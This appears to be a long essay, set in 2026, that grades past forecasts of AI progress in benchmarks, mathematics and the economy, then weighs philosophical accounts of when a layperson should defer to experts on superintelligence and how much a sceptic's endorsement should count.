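People who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder forecasts than people who expected it later, but scored slightly worse. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. Ninety per cent of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and most had come from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so the result doesn't show that believers and sceptics forecast equally well. Thorstad would have been an outlier even in the later group.

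### Too slow by years

Forecasts for 2026 did much worse. In October Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

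In March 2025, Todd wrote that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave even odds that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

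AI nearly reached one end-of-year forecast before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

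Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. On a very hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

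His ranking covers only eighteen months of fast progress, so people who always predict it will rank highest whether or not they understand the field. The same habit produced bad forecasts in the 2010s. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. When the boy reached driving age, Google's cars were carrying passengers only in parts of one city.

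### Twenty-eight years early

The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance of this at 7% by the end of 2027.

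In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) lists what followed. In July Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In September AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The best were worthy of a Fields Medal, and some were wrong. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, on 20 November, too late for He's list.

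A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, and the typical researcher would presumably have given it a small probability. But the forecasters' reasons have held up poorly too. LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in twenty-five years, or said that the rest would need deep new concepts that current methods could not produce. Human mathematicians' record turned out to be a poor reference class for machines. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, and suggested that its age was a hint that it probably wouldn't be solved soon.

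A few people did foresee AI's progress in mathematics. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that machines had overtaken humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. His colleagues assumed he was joking, because two data points can't establish a trend. He was right about the date, but his argument was as weak as they thought. The mathematicians who examined the Erdős result in May had better evidence. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the proof to one of the field's best journals without hesitation, and bet that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, which proved correct about four months later.

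### Sceptics and enthusiasts by name

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Like Marcus's 2022 article about deep learning hitting a wall, this was a prominent failure that came from underestimating what models would do in the next few years.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville made a smaller error, but he gave a reason that evidence could overturn, and he changed his mind when it did. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He doubted that they were the right tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) said that the models were now close to the best humans and that their solutions to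 open mathematical problems had removed his reason for doubt. In September an AI won the quarterly forecasting contest he had been discussing.

Enthusiasts have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions, and by September it had graded five. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was right. The four failures were Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. This score is weak evidence of enthusiasts' overall accuracy, because the sample is tiny and the website chose predictions for their prominence.

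The failures also differ in kind. Predictions like Amodei's may be only a year or so late, if Todd's rule of thumb holds. Hinton made his ten years ago, and the United States now has more radiologists than it did then. He went wrong partly because he inferred what hospitals would do directly from what software could do. Even if a machine reads scans very well, it still needs approval and insurance, and someone still has to talk to the patient.

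### The slow economy

Forecasters who kept those two things apart have done well so far. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026 he could see no large effect on GDP or employment. *High hopes* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia, who reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% in three years and had not changed employment. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his scepticism about AI's benefits, expects a very similar rate of about 0.1% a year for a decade. The executives expect 1.4% over the next three years, and if they are right, Acemoglu's forecast will be too low.

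An older forecasting contest shows a similar split. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation, found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. AI Digest's readers likewise overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, but the figure was about 0.6%.

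Revenue is the exception, having grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This is compatible with flat GDP figures, because $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of the American economy, too small a share to show up in them.

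Acemoglu deserves credit for his forecast, but it does little to distinguish him from the believers. Todd, who thought AGI might come by 2030, also made much the same prediction about the economy up to now.

### From test scores to superintelligence

Most of these records cover a year or two. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but 2040 is about 5,000 days away. Whether forecasting skill extends that far matters more now that AI systems match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still have to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

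Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench is supposed to measure AI research, and by the end of 2025 AI scored above the human experts on it, yet nobody had automated AI research. Its problems are tidy, with quick feedback and little happening at once, while a real project may involve millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar criticism of coding benchmarks, which rarely include missing information or other people to coordinate with.

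Two people can therefore make the same predictions about every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI. If both gave a 90% chance to a score that AI then reached, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so the result favours neither. It would count against a sceptic whose long timeline depended on AI failing the test.

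The researchers' error in mathematics can't simply be subtracted from their other dates. They were about 28 years too late on the famous open problem, and taking 28 years off their date of 2042 for HLMI gives 2014, which is clearly wrong. The same people expected a machine that does every task better than humans twelve years before one that solves a Millennium problem. That isn't quite a contradiction, since humans rarely solve such problems either, but it suggests that the two dates had little to do with each other. A smaller correction is easier to defend. Anyone who expected HLMI late because they thought machines couldn't produce original mathematics should now expect it sooner, while someone whose doubts were about robots, or about research that no program can check, has much less to revise.

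The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

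## When should a layperson defer, and when judge alone?

Most people will form an opinion about superintelligence before the tournament's next results are due in 2030. They can defer, which means adopting someone else's opinion because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons. Or they can read the arguments and decide for themselves. Philosophers have argued for forty years about how to combine the two, mostly without considering AI. Their arguments support more deference than most people practise, but less than its strongest defenders want.

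### Reasons not to think for oneself

Nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, without having the evidence for either. He argued that such a belief can still be rational if the believer has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. A layperson may raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

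Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors could not have explained where a given number in the paper came from. Mathematicians now rely similarly on proof-checking software.

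Hardwig also thought that an expert's word gives a layperson a good reason to believe a claim without being evidence for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that the expert's word is evidence, but keeps the rest of Hardwig's theory. Bayes' rule supports Almassi's view, since an expert is usually more likely to assert a claim if it is true than if it is false.

In a 2005 paper, "Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?", Michael Huemer compares three ways to respond to a public controversy. A person can adopt the opinion of most experts, form no opinion, or collect the arguments on all sides and decide which are best. Huemer thinks the third, which teachers tend to recommend, is usually less reliable than at least one of the others. An amateur who disagrees with an expert consensus is probably wrong, and if the experts still disagree after years of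 study, an amateur is unlikely to settle the matter with a few weekends of reading.

This is good advice about vaccines, but it helps less with superintelligence, where there is no consensus to adopt. Hardwig accepts that a layperson facing divided experts must either suspend belief or form a belief on some basis that isn't rational. But people choosing a career or voting on AI policy will act as though superintelligence had some probability, whether or not they state it. They can still defer to a divided group by adopting its whole range of opinion. Someone who defers to AI researchers in this way will hold a middling probability and expect to revise it.

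Hardwig allows one important exception. A layperson may refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the answer, are lying, or are covering for colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the experts' peers, who can test the argument itself.

### Should an expert's opinion replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that if someone has good grounds to think an authority is more likely than they are to reach the truth, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. People who overrule the authority whenever their own reasons seem strong enough will usually do worse in the long run than people who always follow it.

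Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a patient about 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 34% of the time, and the doctor will be right in 79% of those disagreements. Unless the patient can tell when the doctor is wrong, they will be right more often if they defer.

But the same numbers count against replacing one's reasons completely. When the doctor and the patient agree, they are right 95% of the time. A patient who ignored their own opinion would be 90% confident in every case, when the correct figures are 95% after agreement and 79% after disagreement. The patient should follow the doctor either way, but has more reason to get a second opinion after a disagreement. (If the doctor has already taken account of everything the patient knows, the patient's opinion adds little and Zagzebski is nearly right.)

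Jennifer Lackey's objection is more serious. Suppose a follower regards a religious leader as an authority, and the leader says that something plainly abusive is permissible. On Zagzebski's view, the leader's belief is supposed to replace the follower's own reasons, including the reasons for rejecting this claim. Zagzebski could answer that anyone who says such a thing is not an authority, but the follower would need those same reasons to recognise this. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence, often very strong, and who can be asked to explain themselves.

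Lackey's model, in which laypeople treat an expert as an adviser, suits the AI debate better than one in which the expert's opinion replaces their own reasons. People who let Musk's opinion replace their reasons would have had to accept in November that superintelligence had arrived, instead of asking for his evidence first.

### Disagreement between equals

A layperson rarely disagrees with an expert as an equal, but philosophers have learned most from disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who are equally likely to be right. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of their group's restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

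The other person's answer is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is rather than about the subject itself. It adds no information about the price of the food, but it suggests that someone has made a mistake, and neither friend has special reason to think it was the other.

Adam Elga's equal-weight view, also from 2007, makes this a general rule. Before doing the sum, each friend could have estimated their chance of being right if the two of them disagreed. For peers that estimate is 50%, and Elga thinks it should still be 50% after they disagree.

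Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If the prices on the bill add up to $43 a head, they still support that answer after the friends disagree. On his total-evidence view, people should weigh both the original evidence and the disagreement, so the friend who added correctly need not revise their answer as much as the friend who made the mistake. Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his advice is hard to follow because the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure as the person who got it right.

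Judging alone is easier when a layperson can check the reasoning on paper, as they can in parts of the AI debate. Anyone can verify that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't specify how large each improvement will be, or that the panel's 23% for rapid progress was not a probability. A layperson who has understood these points needn't give them up because a professor has missed them. But a layperson's feeling of certainty is very weak evidence about whether AI will soon learn to choose good research questions.

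### Sixty per cent and twenty per cent

Suppose someone's own reading suggests a 60% chance of superintelligence by a certain date, while the experts they trust say 20%. The simplest compromise is the average, 40%. Another is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two estimates means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5, and 20% is odds of 0.25, so:

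√(1.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.61, and 0.61 / 1.61 ≈ 38%

Equal weights treat the layperson as the experts' peer. To give the experts a weight of *w* instead:

average = (1 − *w*) × 60% + *w* × 20%

pooled odds = 1.5^(1 − *w*) × 0.25^*w*

| Weight on the experts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% | 38% |
| 80% | 28% | 26% |
| 90% | 24% | 23% |

In this example, the weight given to the experts matters far more than the method. On most technical subjects, a layperson should give expert opinion at least 90% of the weight. Experts have shown much less skill at predicting when superintelligence will arrive, so a lower weight may be reasonable there, but only if the layperson has some reason to think their own estimate is no worse.

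The method matters more when someone is very confident. If one person says 50% and another says 0.1%, the average is 25% and the geometric method gives 3%. The average would hardly change if the second person said one in a million instead, which seems wrong because that is a much stronger opinion. But the geometric method has a flaw too, since one person who says exactly zero brings the pooled figure to zero.

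The geometric method also gives the same answer whether people pool their opinions before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two people hold probabilities of 60% and 20%, then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they pool by arithmetic mean, they reach 67% by averaging before they update and 62% by averaging afterwards. With the geometric method, they reach 65% in either order.

Neither method helps if both estimates rest on the same source. Suppose the layperson and the experts both relied on METR's task lengths, and their estimates average 40%. Without that evidence, they would have said 30% and 10%, which average 20%. If the tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real work, the 40% was twice as high as it should have been. Averaging the two estimates didn't correct the mistake because both contained it.

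Completely separate sources cause the opposite problem. Suppose both sides started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then saw entirely different evidence. Going from 10% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 13.5, and going from 10% to 20% takes a ratio of 2.25. Someone who had both sets of evidence should multiply the ratios:

1/9 × 13.5 × 2.25 ≈ 3.4, or about 77%

The experts' lower figure should make the layperson more confident here, because the experts have also found evidence in favour. This seldom applies fully to AI, where most people have read about the same results. Still, a compromise between two estimates makes most sense when people have seen much the same evidence and interpreted it differently. Anyone combining their estimate with an expert's should first find out what the expert's is based on.

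### Who counts as a peer?

The friends in the restaurant know each other's records at arithmetic. People who disagree about superintelligence have no comparable records to go by. A believer who decides that LeCun is no peer because he underestimates language models is using the disputed question to disqualify him. A sceptic who dismisses Amodei for overestimating them does the same. Christensen requires people to judge an opponent's reliability independently of the reasoning behind their own side of the dispute. Otherwise anyone could keep any opinion by deciding that whoever rejects it must be unreliable.

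Elga imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about many moral and factual questions connected with it. Once they set aside everything in dispute, too little remains for either to judge how reliable the other is. He concluded that neither has to treat the other as a peer, so the equal-weight view does not require them to move halfway towards each other's views. Believers and sceptics about AI are often in the same position. They disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and also about what benchmarks measure, whether language models understand anything and how fast companies change.

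People can make the comparison fairer by agreeing on predictions in advance, but good short-range forecasters in the 2022 tournament were as divided about catastrophe as bad ones. People can also be slower to accuse each other of bias. According to a review in The Philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne argues that people may see bias in others because they are biased towards overlooking their own.

The researcher Carl Shulman, in an online discussion of Lewis (2017), *In defence of epistemic modesty*, says he thinks that judging who is a peer often takes detailed knowledge of the dispute. He therefore advises a reader impressed by an argument to find out what the specialists who reject it say, and whether they claim to know something the reader doesn't. He did this with the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics. The physicists on each side had published their arguments and knew the other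 side's, so he felt able to compare them.

The same check is harder for AI, because researchers at the leading companies do claim to know something that outsiders don't, and much of their evidence is confidential.

### Would the field have corrected the error?

Gregory Lewis, whose essay Shulman was discussing, makes the strongest case for deference in this debate. He thinks people should give their own impression that a claim is true no more weight than the impression of someone else who is equally reliable. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and nobody who can read the clock would adjust it towards the sundial. His rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question and believe what they believe, or to have little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

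When people object, as they often do, that the experts are biased, Lewis asks "How are you better?" Showing that economists are ideological, for example, doesn't help an amateur who is just as ideological and knows less economics. He is equally suspicious of amateurs who think they have found a decisive argument. They can publish it, and if the experts who read it are unpersuaded, it was probably weaker than it looked.

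One objection is that few philosophers accept such a strong form of modesty, so a modest person should defer to them and give it up. Lewis makes an exception for opinions about modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, is the best-known argument on the other side. He asks whether anyone in a field would have gained by correcting an error. An amateur can't expect to find an underpriced share, because thousands of professionals would already have made money by buying it. But central bankers don't get rich by improving monetary policy, and companies may have no way to profit from testing a cheap treatment. His own examples were the Bank of Japan, which he thought had kept money far too tight, and his wife's winter depression, which he treated with much brighter lights than are usually used.

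Lewis replied that this position holds only if experts fail in this way often enough for a careful amateur to beat them in a fair number of cases, and the amateur can tell which cases those are. He found Yudkowsky's examples weak, because the criticism of the Bank of Japan came from a recognised economist and the lighting had helped only one patient. He credited the online community around Yudkowsky with one big success, AI, and little else. One success doesn't prove much, though it is awkward for Lewis that it was on this subject. The community's success, however, was in taking powerful AI seriously before most experts did, and several of its members' predicted dates were badly wrong.

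Yudkowsky's question is still worth asking about timelines. Would anyone have gained by correcting a mistaken date for superintelligence? Universities promote researchers for their papers, and nobody will lose a job in 2047 because of a survey answer from 2024. The heads of AI companies attract investment by predicting early dates. Investors stand to gain from an accurate forecast, but a share price also depends on competition, regulation and much else. So errors could easily have survived among academics and executives.

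That gives a layperson a reason to trust both groups' dates less, but not to expect an earlier or later date. People who conclude that the academics must be complacent, or that the executives must be selling hype, still have to answer Lewis's question. Incentives are much better on narrower matters, because rival companies and ambitious graduate students would love to expose a false benchmark score or an invalid proof. A layperson can usually defer on such results once specialists have had time to check them.

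Lewis also describes a compromise that suits AI well, which is to work out for oneself how the parts of a question fit together and to take the probability of each part from the people who know it best. He gives the example of astronomers who once dismissed space travel. They and the early rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration needed, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. Someone could similarly ask AI researchers whether machines will automate AI research, and economists how quickly businesses would then change. (Nobody has a comparable claim to expertise on whether automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence.)

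### What sensible people would think if they knew

Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, takes a position between Lewis's and Yudkowsky's. He recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and wanted to get the answer right. The members should be people whom many others would recognise as trustworthy, for instance because of academic or business success. This matters because someone who picks the people they find most impressive will tend to pick people who share their blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of those with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. Such people would mostly defer to physicists about physics, but only partly to economists about the economy.

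This allows more independence than Lewis does. A person can disagree with nearly everyone in the coalition if its members would change their minds on seeing that person's evidence. The person can test this by trying to convince some of them, which isn't the same as winning an argument. Beckstead imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary high-school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because more knowledgeable people could have answered the creationist's arguments. Someone who loses an argument about AI to Yudkowsky or Marcus is in a similar position.

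Beckstead also gives more weight to people's opinions than to the reasons they offer, because people can be right without knowing why. On Java, traditional healers treated night-blind children by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then gave the children the liver to eat, which they didn't regard as part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children lacked. Similarly, LeCun's doubts about language models may be sound even if his car-wash example is weak. But villagers could see whether the children recovered. People who forecast superintelligence get no such feedback, so there is less reason to trust their opinions when they can't defend them.

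Beckstead trusts common sense less when people have little to lose by being wrong, as in religion and politics, and the belief that superintelligence is far off surely belongs in that category. He also thinks his method is weakest when ignoring common sense could bring a large benefit, has little downside and gives a quick answer. Whether AI can do part of one's job is a good example, since anyone can test this in an afternoon.

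### Deferring to Yudkowsky

People who stop trusting the majority often defer to one impressive dissenter instead. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. It frightened many readers, although it contained little new argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) by urging people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his risk estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent years on the subject.

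Garfinkel's evidence was a series of bold predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he forecast a self-improving AI that he expected his own small team to build, and the team began a new programming language, Flare, to build it. In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement making an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world, without needing much computing power. Garfinkel's criticism of that last prediction has held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 took enormous amounts of computing power and data to build.

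Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. In a follow-up, he wrote that he should either have defended his advice about deference more fully or left it out, but he stood by his claim that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. That seems fair, because a list of someone's worst forecasts is enough to show that their confidence is a poor guide, even though it can't show how often they are right.

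Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that cautious people look reliable because they predict so little. For anyone who opens up a new subject, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still take Yudkowsky's general outlook very seriously. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills.

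Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, gave an example where the probability matters a great deal. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent a pandemic from ending humanity matters only in the one case in 10,000 where people survive AI. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that people should divide their time and money among a few coherent outlooks, giving each the most weight on the issues most central to it, rather than copy single numbers from anyone. Ngo's argument is more convincing on the question of whose ideas to read, but Garfinkel and Shah make the better case about whose probabilities to use.

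An earlier dispute about Yudkowsky helps separate his reliability from his arguments. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) accused him of an inflated sense of his importance, in terms its author later regretted. One commenter pointed out that most of Yudkowsky's beliefs, such as that the world was in danger, were about the world and not about him. If he overrated his abilities, that was a reason to doubt he would solve the problem, but it did not show that there was no problem.

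Agreement among his admirers adds little evidence, because many of them joined the community through his writing. *Ingroup deference* suggests a good rule for such cases, which is to move towards what outsiders think if a community's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start. The same rule applies to people who follow Marcus because they already disliked the AI companies.

LeCun and Marcus are dissenters too, at least compared with the company heads, although most of the academics surveyed in 2025 shared their doubts about current methods. A reader who wouldn't dismiss everything Yudkowsky says because of his 2008 basement scenario should treat Marcus's 2022 claim about a "wall" the same way. It is a reason to discount Marcus's confidence about what language models can't do, but his arguments still need an answer.

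### Two numbers instead of one

When people adjust their opinions towards other people's, those opinions become less useful to anyone who wants to pool them. In Lewis's example, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice and Charlie each think 40%, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice has already talked to Adam, moved to 60%, and reports only that figure, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times.

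His solution is to report both estimates, one based on the evidence alone and one that also allows for other people's opinions. People discussing his essay called the first an "impression" and the second a "belief", and traced the distinction to a 2008 blog post by Hal Finney. One compared the problem to "herding" among pollsters, who make the average of polls less accurate by adjusting their results towards one another's.

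Another participant in the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People guessed in turn, each combining the crowd's average so far with their own observation. Individuals guessed best when they put about 78% weight on the crowd's average and 22% on their own observation. But such a guess moves the crowd's average only 22% as far as reporting the observation alone would, so the crowd took longer to reach the right answer. The participant had not published the simulations, and the 78% figure depends on their assumptions, but the conflict between individual and group accuracy is real. People can avoid it by reporting both their observation and their adjusted guess, because each person can then act on the adjusted guess while the crowd averages the observations.

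Experts have the strongest duty to separate their raw impressions from beliefs they have adjusted for other people's views, because other people collect their answers. If researchers give a date for high-level machine intelligence partly because they remember the last survey, the next survey will partly repeat it. Surveys could reduce this problem by asking for both the raw impression and the adjusted belief. This would also make track records fairer because, as Ngo pointed out, people who publish their raw impressions will look more overconfident than people who publish only adjusted beliefs, even if their judgement is just as good.

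No impression of AI is completely independent, since everyone has heard what Altman and Musk think. Most laypeople need only say which experts they relied on and how much. The person who began at 60% might say, "60% on my own reading, but 26% once I allow for the experts." A friend who heard only the 26% and averaged it with the experts' 20% would count the experts twice.

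## How much should a prominent sceptic's endorsement count?

Surveys pool thousands of opinions, but most people hear about expert opinion through one well-known person at a time, and converts attract particular attention. When someone who used to dismiss superintelligence starts to warn about it, believers treat the news as stronger evidence than another warning from Yudkowsky. They are partly right, but the strength of the evidence depends on what exactly the person endorsed, what they believed before, and how many similar people looked at the same arguments and didn't change their minds.

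### Kruel writes to the experts

In the summer of 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German reader of the online forum LessWrong, wanted to know whether to believe the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel (2010) admitted that he couldn't judge the institute's arguments. They seemed consistent, but he noted that good fiction does too, and that no third party had reviewed them. So he asked why Vinge, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson, who all knew the subject, were not using all their influence to warn the world, and why Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had not signalled their support.

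Yudkowsky told him to read more of the arguments, and added that scientists rarely work through very long ones from outsiders because "There's no prestige payoff for them in it". This plausibly explains the silence. If the experts would have kept quiet whether or not the institute was right, their silence was not evidence that it was wrong. But the institute still lacked the support that a favourable outside review would have given it.

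Kruel then wrote to some experts himself. One of the first to answer, whom he didn't name, called the institute's ideas religious thinking dressed up as rationality and said Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. Kruel later added a warning that parts of this reply might be false.

From 2011 Kruel sent academics a standard list of questions. The *interview series on risks from ai* names 36 people who answered, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel asked them for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and for the probability that such an AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. This was much better than asking whether they supported the institute, because the answers could later be checked against what happened.

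Others could still pick out the answers they liked. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, published *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, which reassured readers that "the experts" saw limits to what AI could do, but it was describing the answers of only two of the 36 respondents.

### What Carrier recommended

Luke Muehlhauser, a well-known atheist blogger, became the institute's executive director and took its case directly to sceptics. By then it had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote "What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?" for the blog of Chris Hallquist, who explained that the article set out the issues so that sceptics could apply their usual tools and reach their own conclusions, not so that they would believe everything Muehlhauser did.

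The historian Richard Carrier, himself a prominent atheist, wrote that anyone who read only one thing on the subject should read this article, and called it "a model example of how to approach speculative claims like this generally". He was endorsing its way of examining the claims, and didn't write that the Singularity would happen, or when. He would presumably have praised a clear and well-referenced article whether or not superintelligence was near, so his recommendation is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

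Carrier wasn't a convert either, since he had said in an earlier interview with Kruel, *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability*, that he already followed and supported the institute's work. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. He also shared much of the institute's concern about the danger, and thought that AI would probably cause deaths or other catastrophes at some point and that developers weren't taking the risk seriously enough. But he expected humans to regain control quickly, and he put the chance of an AI powerful enough to stop them from switching it off at less than one in a hundred billion billion. Readers complained that this was wildly overconfident, and they were right, because nobody has strong enough evidence about a machine that doesn't exist to justify odds that low.

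The people who commented on Carrier's recommendation were less impressed than he was. One, who had worked on human-like AI for about fifteen years, wrote that the impressive results all came from tightly controlled conditions and a lot of human tweaking. Apple's Siri, for example, could bring up a map but could not explain why driving off a cliff might be a bad idea. This commenter thought human-like AI might be impossible, and Carrier replied that engineers might copy the human brain. Another commenter, a programmer studying computational linguistics, thought human-like AI was probable but expected slow improvement rather than a sudden leap.

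Siri's trouble with cliffs is now a dated example, since any chatbot can explain the problem. Still, both commenters had more relevant experience than Carrier, and hardly anyone would have reported their opinions as news. World of Weird Things' *the fuzzy, shapeless future of organized skepticism* (2013) describes the same mismatch from its author's own experience. He was a technology professional cited mostly for doubting the Singularity, but he found that recognition for denouncing pseudoscience did little to promote the subject he knew best. People become famous sceptics by exposing psychics and quack medicine, which does little to prepare them for forecasting AI.

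The most famous of these sceptics, the magician James Randi, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. According to a writer for the sceptics' blog Skepchick who was there, Randi was impressed by the science but did not embrace the Singularity. The writer had compared some believers to the Millerites, who expected the world to end in the 1840s, and was pleasantly surprised to find the people at the summit sober and rational. Asked whether the Singularity would happen, the writer still answered "I don't know". Meeting sensible believers is a good reason to think better of them, but it is little evidence of when the Singularity will happen.

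### One convert or one in twenty

Suppose a reader gives a speculative claim about AI a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that a well-known sceptic has endorsed it. Suppose also (these numbers are invented) that this sceptic endorses 30% of the speculative claims that are true and 3% of those that are false. The likelihood ratio is 30/3, or 10, and Bayes' rule gives:

1/9 × 10 = 10/9, or about 53%

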